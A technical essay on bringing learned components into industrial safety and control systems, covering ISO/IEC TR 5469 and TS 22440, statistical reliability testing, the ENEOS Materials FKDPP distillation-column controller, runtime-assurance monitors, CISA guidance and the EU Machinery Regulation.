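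The network's class depends on whether engineers can make sense of its nine numbers. TR 5469 allows trained parameters to count as Class I if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. This network is small enough, because each of its two intermediate values is either positive or zero. The whole network therefore amounts to four rules for the level *x* and the outflow *y*, before the cut-off at 0 and 1:

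| *x* below 0.84 + 0.1*y*? | *x* below 0.75 + 0.5*y*? | Valve opening |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3.22 − 3.8*x* + 0.7*y* |
| yes | no | 2.62 − 3*x* + 0.3*y* |
| no | yes | 0.7 − 0.8*x* + 0.4*y* |
| no | no | 0.1 |

An engineer can review these rules like any other program and would probably object to the last one, which leaves the valve 10 per cent open when the tank is full. Class I therefore means that existing methods can determine whether a component is good enough, not that it is. A network with 300 neurons could have far too many such rules for anyone to read. It would be Class II, provided a verifier can prove the properties that matter.

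A valve network that keeps learning in use would also be at level C, where the table does not allow it. To move it to level D, engineers would have to ensure that the network cannot influence the shutdown. A fixed program could close the inlet at nine metres whatever the network commands, so a bad command could no longer raise the liquid to 9.6 metres. The network might still open and close the valve so often that the valve wears out and sticks open, so the program would also have to limit the valve's movements.

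The alternative is to freeze the network and retrain it offline. TR 5469 suggests planning for such changes during development, with a protocol that defines what triggers a new model and which checks it must pass. Engineers can manage this for one update a year, but if the network changed every hour, they would have 8,760 modifications a year to verify.

A language model that drafts code for the shutdown belongs at level B1 or B2, depending on whether "automated decision-making of the function" is possible. It is unclear whether this phrase refers to decisions by the finished program or by the language model. If it refers to the program, the level is B1, because the program closes a valve without human approval. If it refers to the language model, having a person review every draft could lower the level to B2.

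On its own, the language model is Class III, because nobody can establish what it will write. But engineers can check its draft like any other structured text. It seems reasonable to count this checking as the additional method that makes the tool Class II, although TR 5469 does not cover this case.

Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, describe a more cautious approach at the chip maker NVIDIA. Language models there check the software requirements for a vehicle operating system but cannot edit them, and a person decides what to do about each finding. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that checking all the related documents against one another by hand would take tens of thousands of working days. They want to let AI write such documents only after the reviewing tools have proved reliable.

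Di Miscio and Saracino expect their tool to fall into the lowest of the three tool confidence levels in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They argue that later steps will very probably catch its errors. But some of those steps depend on people, and the two list complacency when the tool finds nothing as a risk. They therefore adjust the tool to miss fewer defects, even though this causes more false alarms, and do not allow its results to be the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

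### From the hazard analysis to the training data

For Class II components, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: collecting data, training, and computing outputs in use. For each stage, developers list the properties they need, choose methods to achieve them and set criteria for accepting the result. The properties include how well people can understand the component's decisions, how well its specification covers its operating environment, and how it responds to manipulated inputs or to conditions that drift away from the training data.

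The most useful part of this is the link between the data and the hazard analysis. TR 5469 poses four questions about the data, which are easy to apply to the tank:

1. Do the data include every hazardous scenario? The weekday records contain no nearly full tank without outflow, so the valve network fails here.
2. Do the test data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, such as foam on the fuel or a slow valve?
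3. Are there enough examples of each situation, and are they diverse enough?
4. Does the result stay stable under small changes in the input? One centimetre of level changes the valve opening by at most 0.38 percentage points, which is acceptable.

Asking the first question would have revealed the missing weekends before anyone trained the network, but only if the people who analysed the hazards had thought of a weekend without deliveries.

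The gap is harder to fix than one in a hand-written program, where an engineer could add one line that closes the valve. Adding weekend records to the training data may change all nine numbers, and therefore the behaviour on weekdays too. TR 5469 describes the general problem that developers cannot test the effect of the data for one hazard separately from the rest.

Some of the methods work outside the network. A conventional program can limit the network's commands, for example, but TR 5469 warns that tight limits can leave the network doing little more than imitating the limiter. The limits also have to allow for the time the plant takes to respond. If the tank fills at a millimetre per second and the valve needs 30 seconds to shut, the limiter has to act by 9.57 metres to stop the level going above 9.6. Developers can also combine the outputs of several networks by voting. Networks trained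 on the same data tend to have the same gaps, so TR 5469 suggests varying the data, the development teams, the sensors and the hardware.

One worked example in TR 5469 is a mobile robot in a warehouse. A network turns camera images into a map of distances, and a conventional program stops the robot if something is too close. TR 5469 places the network at level A1 and in Class II. To support this, it works through one property, whether the network can be verified, and then states that the same analysis applies to the others. The table lists criteria such as "Pixel level KPIs" (key performance indicators) and "Test plans" but sets no numerical limits, so a developer could fill it in equally well for a network that misses one person in a hundred or one in a million.

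### Thirty million hours without a failure

A developer might hope to skip all this by running the component for long enough. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of *T* hours without one is e^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, the test has to last until this probability has dropped to 5 per cent:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 3/λ

For functions in continuous use, SIL 3 begins at fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. For that limit, the calculation gives about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years. The next table shows the results for each SIL. Its last column is for functions that act rarely, and gives the number of successful demands instead of hours.

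| SIL | Hours without a dangerous failure | Years | Successful demands in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 34 | 29 |
| 2 | 3 million | 340 | 299 |
| 3 | 30 million | 3,400 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 300 million | 34,000 | 29,956 |

A single failure during the SIL 3 test raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, even if the failure was bad luck. If the developers retrain the network to correct the error, they have a new component and the count starts again from zero.

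Using many plants or simulators can shorten the waiting time. A thousand identical plants would collect 30 million hours of operation in 3.4 years, and a thousand simulated tanks running at a hundred times normal speed would need less than two weeks. For a shutdown function, a simulator could produce 2,995 demands in an afternoon.

The calculation assumes that testers notice every dangerous failure, that the hours are independent of each other, and that each operating condition is as common in the test as in service. These assumptions are hard to satisfy. TR 5469 calls the similarity between test data and real operation a key assumption of such statistics. The valve network could pass 30 million simulated weekday hours and still let the tank fill towards the brim on the first weekend without outflow. Repeating the same weekday adds no evidence, because a frozen network without stored values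 always gives the same output for the same input.

Realistic demands are hard to obtain for shutdown functions. A tank might reach its trip level once in ten years, often because something else has already gone wrong, as with the stuck gauge at Buncefield. Nobody has records of 2,995 such events, so they have to be simulated, and the simulator's developers may overlook the same circumstances as the network's developers.

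TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events in tests more often than they occur in service. This greatly reduces the amount of testing needed, but engineers still need to know how often the events really occur so that they can weight the failures. If quiet weekends are 100 times as common in the test as in service, a failure on one of them counts as a hundredth of a failure.

The same calculation applies to hand-written programs, which is a good reason for IEC 61508 to prescribe working practices for software instead of a failure-rate test. For learned components, the other evidence is weaker too. If engineers could neither review a SIL 3 network nor trace it to its requirements, they would have to rely on a failure-rate test that nobody can carry out properly.

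### Whether a network belongs in a safety function

Some engineers conclude that learned components should stay out of safety functions. Veljanovska and Doran (2025), in *Workflow for Safe-AI*, explain that a trained weight has no meaning that an engineer can defend before an independent authority, whereas every parameter in a conventional safety function has one. The tank's trip level of 9.6 metres, for example, follows from its height and the time the valve takes to close.

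Their solution is to use a network without relying on its output alone. In their example, a network recognises objects by their shape, and a fixed algorithm must confirm the result. The algorithm extracts the object's outline, measures the distance from the centre to the edge all the way round, and converts these distances into a short string of letters to compare with other strings. To guard against hardware errors, the computer extracts the edges twice and compares the results. Doran and Veljanovska point out that dependability then rests on the checking algorithm, so the programs used for training need no safety qualification.

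This works for objects with a fixed outline, when the main danger is a false recognition. It is less helpful for detecting people, whose outlines vary. If the network misses someone, the algorithm may also have nothing to confirm.

Another argument for keeping neural networks out of safety functions is that conventional equipment is often good enough. For example, a float switch already detects a full tank well enough that a network would offer no useful improvement. Becker and colleagues report that a 2020 ISO/IEC document on trustworthy AI makes this argument and refers readers to conventional protection, such as light barriers, for safety-critical functions.

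The argument against a complete ban is that it would give up risk reduction for hazards that conventional equipment handles badly. A light barrier stops a machine whenever anything crosses a line, whether a person or a pallet. This works at a fixed workstation but is impractical for a vehicle driving through a busy warehouse. According to Becker and colleagues, trained models can outperform conventional software at recognising objects, so vehicles that use them to avoid collisions could work in more places. If a machine has no other protection against hitting people, a network that misses one person in 50 would reduce the risk by a factor of 50, which is within the range of SIL 1.

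The choice should therefore depend on whether an adequate conventional alternative exists. Most process plants have one, so a network in the shutdown function would add uncertainty without any benefit. For machines that move among people, a standard that allows networks at low SILs, with evidence suited to them, seems better than a ban. At higher SILs, today's evidence is too weak, except perhaps for small networks with a complete proof.

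Plants can also use a network as an extra safeguard without relying on it. TR 5469 places AI at level C if it clearly reduces the risk further and its failure would not make the risk unacceptable. At Buncefield, a camera whose network recognised petrol running down a tank wall might have raised the alarm after the gauge and the switch failed. The SIL calculation would exclude the camera, so the camera's errors could not invalidate the result.

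### Requirements, guidance and examples in TS 22440

A manufacturer cannot claim conformity with TR 5469, because technical reports only provide information. It therefore describes what developers typically consider rather than what they must do. According to Nemko Digital, an AI compliance consultancy, the report serves as a foundation for standards such as TS 22440.

Part 1 of TS 22440 contains the requirements, part 2 gives guidance, and part 3 gives examples of application. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the German standards body DIN on its planned adoption of TS 22440, developers are supposed to use part 1 together with the functional safety standards for their field, so it will supplement IEC 61508 rather than replace it.

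The scope of TS 22440 is close to that of TR 5469 and covers the same three uses of AI, but it adds the verification of safety functions to the tasks for which engineers may use AI tools. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the British standards body's notice on part 2, adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. In that notice, the document applies to all types of AI but gives specific details only for machine learning. BSI's notice on part 3 has the same scope, with examples in place of guidance.

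ISO and IEC's subcommittee on AI prepared TR 5469. TS 22440 is the work of a joint working group that also includes the IEC subcommittee responsible for functional safety. That subcommittee's involvement should make it easier to align the new document with the next edition of IEC 61508.

ISO/IEC registered parts 1 and 2 as new projects on 6 May 2024. The vote on a committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC entry. A committee draft is an early version on which national standards bodies comment, so its examples can still change considerably before publication.

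The car industry already has a comparable document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which includes requirements for conformity and explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems. Plant engineers can borrow ideas from it, but it cannot replace a standard for their own equipment.

### Prescribing a process and defining a language

IEC 61508 and TS 22440 are process standards, which define what developers do and what they record. An assessor checks this by reading hazard analyses, test plans and descriptions of data, and by questioning the people who wrote them. IEC 61131-3 is a language standard, which defines the result of a program, so a tester can check a controller by running a program on it. For example, if an on-delay timer is preset to half a second, its output must still be off at 0.3 seconds.

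Two companies can both comply with TS 22440 and still train networks that control the same tank's valve differently. If their training records come from different operators, one network may open the valve by 5 per cent at a level of 9.5 metres and the other by 15 per cent. If the companies instead load the same frozen network into two controllers that comply with IEC 61131-3, the openings should agree except perhaps in the last digit.

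Neither kind of standard ensures that a component behaves correctly. Developers can document every step of a process and still overlook conditions such as a quiet weekend, and a compliant controller will then reproduce the error.

The two kinds also depend on each other. IEC 61508 calls for a suitable programming language and a safe subset of it, but somebody first has to define that language. ONNX's planned safety profile would provide such a subset for networks, and VNN-LIB provides a notation for the formal methods that IEC 61508 already lists. Together they could make some of the rows that TR 5469 classifies as very difficult much easier to satisfy.

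They would not help with the row on tracing the system's safety requirements to the software's. TR 5469 illustrates that row with the requirement to detect all pedestrians on a road, because nobody can list in advance every case, such as a person in a wheelchair.

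## Learned control at a Japanese chemical plant

It is easier to specify what a distillation column should do than what a pedestrian-detection system should do. The column has to keep its liquid near a set level and make a pure enough product, using as little steam as possible. Since 2022, a learned component has operated two valves on a column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the controller, called FKDPP.

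### Two valves that resisted automation

Butadiene and the substances mixed with it boil at similar temperatures, so the column needs steady conditions to separate them. The column gets its heat from steam and waste heat, and operators want to use as much waste heat as possible. According to Yokogawa (2022), rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature.

Conventional control could not handle this. The plant had tried its distributed control system (DCS), the network of controllers that runs a large plant, and advanced process control, which uses a model of the process to adjust the targets of simpler controllers. Operators therefore set the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, or nearly 100 times a day. This figure comes from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report on a talk that Yoshiro Sakura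 of ENEOS Materials gave at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Yokogawa states the valves' purpose but not which flows they control.

### How FKDPP learned

FKDPP uses reinforcement learning. It tries valve movements in a simulator, receives a score for the result and gradually learns which movements score highly. For this column, the score might rise when the level is close to its target and fall when steam use goes up. If the score gives steam use too much weight, the program learns to save steam and let the level drift from its target. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, calls the design of this scoring rule the key to the method.

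FKDPP stands for "factorial kernel dynamic policy programming". A kernel method evaluates a new situation by comparing it with known ones, so FKDPP is a learned component but not a neural network. "Factorial" means that FKDPP chooses a movement for each valve separately. Ten valves with five possible movements each have almost ten million combinations but only 50 separate movements. Dynamic policy programming is a training method that penalises large changes of strategy between rounds.

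The companies moved from the simulator to the column in stages:

1. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, and FKDPP practised on it.
2. Engineers fed the trained model past and live plant data, and checked whether its commands were stable and satisfied experienced operators. If its behaviour was hard to explain, they returned to training.
3. For six months, operators read the model's suggestions and entered the ones they accepted.
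4. The model then controlled the valves directly.

The tests on past data could show whether a suggestion was plausible, but not what effect it would have had, because the recorded level resulted from the operator's settings. The six months of review showed the effects of the suggestions that operators accepted, but those they rejected remained untested on the real column.

FKDPP seems to be frozen between versions. Yokogawa uses "self-learn" for the work on the simulator and describes later changes as new versions of the model.

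### The results and who reports them

The first trial of direct control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reported that all products met their specifications and that "basically, no human intervention was required". The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced the formal adoption of FKDPP in March 2023. Sakura told the 2026 conference that FKDPP had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

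The best-known result is a 40 per cent cut in steam use and the related CO₂ emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the baseline is only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. Yokogawa does not give the tonnages, but if a column used ten tonnes of steam an hour and two of them went into maintaining the level, the saving would be 0.8 tonnes an hour, or 8 per cent of the total.

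All these figures come from the two companies. European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* attributes its claims to them, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Japan's industry ministry, METI, subsidised the project and includes it in *令和２年度 産業保安高度化推進事業 スマート保安事例集*, a collection of case studies with comments from the companies. The managers who set up the project had served together on the committee that wrote METI's guidelines for assessing AI in plants. An outsider would need the plant's steam and level records to check the results.

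Even if the companies' account is accurate, four years of operation, or about 35,000 hours, is too short to support a SIL. Even SIL 1 in continuous use would take about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. FKDPP does ordinary control and doesn't need a SIL, but its record would not justify using it in a safety function.

The record also seems to cover more than one model. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, reports that a new and more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old model would also have worked after the shutdown. But if the customer story is right, the 35-day trial tested a different version from the one that ran for the following year.

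### What protected the column

"The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura told the conference. The companies mention several other barriers, mostly without details. An interlock is logic that blocks or stops equipment under stated conditions. A safety instrumented system consists of the separate sensors, logic and valves that carry out safety functions.

| Protection | What the companies report | What remains unclear |
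|---|---|---|
| Limits on valve commands | "rule-based limits" on the model | their values and which program enforces them |
| Operator takeover | operators can stop FKDPP and return to normal DCS operation | how soon they would notice a fault |
| Alarms and interlocks | the existing ones stayed active | what triggers them |
| Safety instrumented system | the plant has "safety instrumentation", and the DCS works with emergency shutoff devices | its functions, SILs and independence |
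| Automatic switch to a simpler controller | not mentioned | whether there is one |

The evidence for output limits dates from the planning stage, when the model was only supposed to advise operators. The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), by Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, lists a requirement that the model's outputs stay within the equipment's allowable safety specifications.

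The 2022 announcement defines an "interlock" as a mechanism that prevents startup unless certain conditions are met. Such a mechanism can keep a pump from starting against a closed valve, but it does not protect a column that is already running. The plant probably also has interlocks that stop equipment, although the definition does not cover them.

During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The calls fit poorly with Yokogawa's claim of "explainable operation". They also show a weakness of relying on operators to take over, since a faster process might not leave time for a phone call.

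### A monitor and a simple controller

An automatic monitor can react within one scan. Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture, or runtime assurance. It puts the learned component under the supervision of an ordinary program, one of the arrangements that TR 5469 covers, and works like this:

1. The PLC reads the sensors and checks whether the readings are plausible.
2. The learned component proposes a command.
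3. The monitor calculates the worst state the plant could reach if the PLC carried out this command for one scan and then switched to a simple, verified controller.
4. If that state is within the limit, the PLC carries out the command. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
5. The learned component regains control only when the plant is well inside the limit, so that the two controllers don't alternate every few scans.

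The safety argument works for any learned component. If the simple controller can keep the plant safe from its present state, and the monitor accepts only commands that will leave it able to do so one scan later, then it remains able to do so in every scan, however bad the learned component's proposals are. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the simple controller and their assumptions about the plant, which is usually much easier than proving that a large network is safe in closed loop.

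The Liaison Council's case studies all use a diagram with similar parts: rule-based monitoring, logic that can overwrite the model's output, and independent interlocks. These parts are examples, so the diagram is not evidence that the Yokkaichi column has them.

### Headroom in a tank

Suppose a network controls the inlet of the ten-metre tank, and the separate shutdown trips at 9.6 metres. The tank has a cross-section of 50 square metres, and the pump delivers up to 0.1 cubic metres per second. With no outflow, the level rises by up to 2 millimetres per second. The simple controller closes the inlet, but the level keeps rising until the valve has shut.

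| Cause of delay | Time | Rise in level |
|---|---|---|
| age of the gauge reading | 3 s | 6 mm |
| monitor and transmission | 2 s | 4 mm |
| closing of the valve | 40 s | 80 mm |
| total | 45 s | 90 mm |

The gauge may also read 20 mm too low, so the monitor must switch at a reading of no more than 9.6 − 0.09 − 0.02 = 9.49 metres. If the engineer chooses 9.40, the real level is at most 9.42 at that moment and peaks at 9.51, 90 mm below the trip. The level would reach 9.6 only if the valve took 85 seconds to close instead of 40.

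The calculation has to use the fastest possible rise. On a normal weekday, with fuel leaving the tank, the level might rise by only 1 mm per second, and a calculation using that rate would allow switching at 9.535 metres. With that setting, the level could reach 9.645 metres on a weekend without outflow and trigger the shutdown.

### When the design fails

The monitor relies on the level gauge, so if the gauge sticks at 8.8 metres, the monitor never switches. A check against the flow meters can catch this, because the level should rise by 120 mm in a minute when the pump runs at full flow and nothing leaves the tank. Slow drift is harder to notice. If the gauge reads 200 mm too low, the real level is already 9.6 metres when the monitor switches at a reading of 9.4 metres.

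A slow fallback uses up the headroom. If dirt makes the valve take three minutes to close, the level passes the trip and rises to 9.79 metres, unless the separate shutdown closes its own valve. The network and the simple controller also share the inlet valve, so if it sticks open, neither can stop the flow. If the fallback is a person, the 90 mm of headroom gives them 45 seconds to notice the problem and close the valve.

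Some processes, such as distillation, have no simple state to fall back on. A distillation column needs continuous control of heat and flow, unlike a tank, which can sit for days with its inlet closed. ENEOS Materials chose this column because conventional control had failed there, so "normal DCS operation" of the two valves presumably means that operators adjust them by hand again. But a simple controller would not have to match FKDPP's efficiency, so it might be able to hold the level safely by using more steam and less waste heat.

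A monitor can also miss hazards it does not measure. In a column, the level can be perfect while too much heat raises the pressure. In the tank, a level monitor would miss the valve wear caused by constant switching. Engineers need a hazard analysis to decide what to monitor. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), clarifies how AI assessment relates to established methods such as HAZOP, in which a team works through deviations like "more flow" or "less heat" for each part of a plant.

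Frequent demands remain a problem even with a monitor. If the simple controller fails in one of every 1,000 takeovers and there is one takeover a day, the level reaches the trip about once in 2.7 years. If the shutdown has the risk reduction factor of 85 from the first section, the tank overflows about once in 230 years. With one takeover a week, it overflows about once in 1,600 years. The monitor should therefore count takeovers and switch the network off permanently when they become too frequent.

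### Networks inside and beside the scan cycle

Some modern PLCs run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies or maintaining a known safe state, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners. The model often comes as an ONNX file, which the manufacturer's software converts into a form the PLC program can call.

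A small network can run within a single scan. One with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and one output needs 5,440 multiplications. A processor that performs 100 million multiplications per second finishes in about 0.05 milliseconds, well within a 10-millisecond scan. An image network with a billion multiplications would take ten seconds on the same processor.

The larger network has to run in parallel with the scan, on a separate processor or computer. The PLC sends it the inputs, continues scanning and collects the result when it is ready. If the result takes 250 milliseconds, it describes the plant as it was 25 scans earlier. Beckhoff, a German manufacturer, offers both arrangements for its TwinCAT controllers, with an inference engine that runs in the controller's real-time tasks and a separate server for larger models.

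Average running time is of little use for the monitor, because a network that usually takes 8 milliseconds but occasionally takes 40 will sometimes delay a 10-millisecond scan. Ordinary networks perform the same number of operations for every input, which makes a worst-case limit easier to establish, but other programs on the same processor can still delay them. When the network runs on a separate computer, the PLC should also treat a late result as a fault, because otherwise it might repeat the last command indefinitely after that computer crashes. For example, it could switch to the simple controller after half a second without a new result. In the tank, this delay adds only 1 mm to the rise.

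The project used an interface package to exchange data with the Yokkaichi control system, so FKDPP probably ran beside that system. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for valves that operators used to adjust every 15 minutes. In February 2023, Yokogawa also began offering its control AI as a service for edge controllers, which are industrial computers installed close to the equipment.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

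CISA and eight other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published their guidance on 3 December 2025. It advises owners of critical infrastructure on using AI in operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment.

The guidance is clearest on safety decisions. CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. The guidance uses "safety" only for functional safety, so the sentence applies to functions like the tank's shutdown. It doesn't rule out using a language model to draft a maintenance report. The agencies see language models mainly in business networks, and smaller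 predictive models in the layers closer to the equipment.

The guidance is less strict about ordinary control. It recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also recommends having a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that trigger the change when the AI performs badly. It sets no numerical thresholds or response times, which would differ from plant to plant.

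The Yokkaichi project predates this advice but was consistent with much of it. The companies used AI only where established methods had failed, tested it away from the plant first and kept a way to return to normal operation. But FKDPP now moves the valves without approval for each step, and the companies do not mention thresholds for stopping it automatically. The guidance does not forbid such a system, and the separate protection makes it easier to justify.

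Some of the security advice suits forecasting better than control. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network and give the AI system no permanent way in. A model that predicts maintenance needs can work like this, but a model that sets valves has to send commands back. Running the control model inside the plant's own network is therefore safer than running it in a remote data centre, which would also add delay.

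The guidance offers little help with functional safety evidence. It warns that AI may not meet the required safety standards and that international AI standards mostly suit office IT. The three technical standards documents it recommends are all about cybersecurity.

The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. At Yokkaichi, the fallback for the two valves appears to be manual operation, but operators who once adjusted them nearly 100 times a day now mainly monitor the column. Anyone hired since 2022 may never have controlled it by hand in bad weather.

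## The EU Machinery Regulation and self-evolving safety components

Companies that sell machines in Europe must obey the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, whereas TR 5469 and the agencies' joint guidance are voluntary. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as presses and robots, as well as safety components sold separately, including those that consist entirely of software.

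Annex III of the Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements. Manufacturers assess the risks, design the machine to meet the requirements that apply, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. They do this alone for most machines, but machines in the Annex I categories may need a conformity assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry it out.

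### The two entries on machine learning

Two of the six entries in Part A of Annex I concern machine learning. Entry 5 covers safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Entry 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind that "have not been placed independently on the market", but it applies only to those systems.

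A learned hand detector sold separately for use in presses would come under entry 5. If a press manufacturer develops the detector and builds it into its own presses, entry 6 applies, and only the detector needs the strict procedure. Neither entry covers a learned component that only does ordinary control, like the one at Yokkaichi, because both require a safety function.

The assessment procedure depends on where the product is listed:

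| Category | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|
| Part A, including the two entries on machine learning | always a notified body |
| Part B, including many hand-fed metal presses and devices that detect people | the manufacturer alone if harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements and the product follows them, otherwise a notified body |
| not listed | the manufacturer alone |

The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each unit. Checking each unit suits one-off machines.

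A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and meets one of four further conditions, which include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk. A new standard, however good, would not exempt a learned safety component from outside assessment, because Part A has no exception for products that follow a standard. The Commission would first have to move the category to Part B.

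### Rules on learning and records

Suppose a trained camera system stops a metal press when it detects a hand. If the system kept learning and became less sensitive after every false alarm, it could gradually stop detecting hands in dark gloves. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III prohibits this. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety function in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, explicitly including during the learning phase. A system that could only learn to stop the press more readily would be easier to defend.

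The same section has three rules for machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy:

- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that these data remain available for one year.

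The first two rules are not limited to safety functions. They could apply to a robot whose learned component only plans ordinary movements.

For all machines, a log of interventions and new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. If the press gets a new network in March 2028 and injures someone that month, an authority investigating in 2030 could still find out which network was installed, but the data on the network's decision might be gone.

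It is also unclear what counts as decision data. A camera that takes 50 images a second produces about 1.6 billion a year. Storing a four-byte score for each image takes about 6 gigabytes, while storing the images at one megabyte each takes about 1.6 million gigabytes. An investigator could tell from the scores that the network missed a hand, but would need the images to find out why.

Section 1.1.9 requires the machine to identify the software it needs for safe operation and to collect evidence of any change to that software. This is easy for a frozen model, because a checksum of the file identifies it. If the weights are stored separately, ONNX's optional checksum for them would be useful.

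### Presumption of conformity and the missing standards

Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If a press standard specifies how far a light barrier must be from the tool, a manufacturer who keeps that distance doesn't have to justify it from first principles. The presumption doesn't apply to a camera that relies on a learned model if the standard doesn't cover it.

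In January 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for new and revised machinery standards. Its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) list the standards requested, including standards for safety functions that depend on self-evolving components using machine learning. Priority standards were due by 20 January 2026, and later ones are due by 20 January 2034.

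The Commission's machinery experts met in Brussels three months after the first deadline. The draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (European Commission, 2026), record a review of about 670 existing standards. The Commission planned to restrict their coverage where they do not meet new requirements, such as those on AI safety. It had not yet published its first list of standards under the new Regulation, and the minutes mention no finished standard for learned safety functions.

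| Document | Status | Value for a learned safety function |
|---|---|---|
| New harmonised standards on self-evolving safety functions | requested in 2025, none reported by April 2026 | would give a presumption of conformity |
| Existing machinery standards | under review, restrictions expected for AI | cover other parts of the machine |
| EN 50742, on protection against corruption | draft, publication planned for October 2026 | would cover tampering with software and data |
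| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | published in 2024 | guidance, no presumption |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | in preparation | requirements, but no presumption unless a harmonised standard adopts them |

If the standards bodies miss a deadline and no suitable standard is likely within a reasonable time, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself. These give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards.

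### What an assessor can use now

Without a harmonised standard, an assessor has to work from the requirements in Annex III. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. For the camera, that could mean using IEC 61508 for the electronics and TR 5469 for the training data.

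Some requirements in Annex III are concrete enough to test. For example, a protective device must prevent people from reaching parts that are moving. Suppose a press relies on a camera and a neural network to detect hands. If the camera needs 20 milliseconds to capture an image, the network needs 30 to process it and the press takes 150 to stop, the whole response takes 0.2 seconds. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 32 centimetres in that time, so the system must detect it at least 32 centimetres from the tool.

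The absence or failure of a component must also stop the press or keep it from starting. An assessor can check this by unplugging the camera. A network that does not detect a gloved hand is a harder case, because every component is working as designed.

Statistical tests are more practical for a camera that detects hands near a press than for a tank's shutdown, because testers can easily simulate a hand near the press. With a dummy hand and four trials a minute, 2,995 trials take about 12 and a half hours. If the camera detects the hand every time, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one hand in 1,000, but only for the kinds of gloves, sleeves and lighting included in the test.

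Annex III allows a manufacturer to fall short of an objective that the state of the art cannot meet, as long as the machine comes as close as possible. This allowance is a weak justification for using an unreliable camera if a light barrier would protect the same press.

### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could be read narrowly, to cover only components that keep changing in use, or broadly, to also cover a frozen model, because its behaviour came from training.

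The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours the narrow reading, since a frozen network changes only when somebody replaces it. Annex III also requires the risk assessment to include hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and a camera with a frozen network has no intended evolution. Annex II, an indicative list of safety components, has separate entries for "Software ensuring safety functions" and for self-evolving components, and a frozen network fits easily under the software entry.

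Cristal Standards (2025), a trade blog, supports the broad reading, which it calls "capability-based". It argues that the rules should apply to sophisticated behaviour from machine learning whether the learning takes place before or after the sale. A blog has little authority, but a recital in the European Commission's request for standards uses similar language, equating high-risk AI in machinery with safety systems that have self-evolving behaviour. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also covers systems that do not adapt after deployment, so the two are equivalent only if frozen models count as self-evolving. However, the recital was written to explain a request to standards bodies, and the Commission may have worded it loosely.

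The purpose of Part A also supports the broad reading, because frozen networks lack standards too and the methods for assessing their risks are just as uncertain. A weaker argument is that the narrow reading leaves the two entries covering almost nothing, since section 1.2.1 prohibits hazardous changes during learning. However, a component that learns within safe limits would still need an outside check of those limits.

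The Regulation's recitals do not settle the question. One recital lists "learning" and "adaptability" among the refinements to machinery that are "already in place or to be expected", which describes a trend but does not define the legal term.

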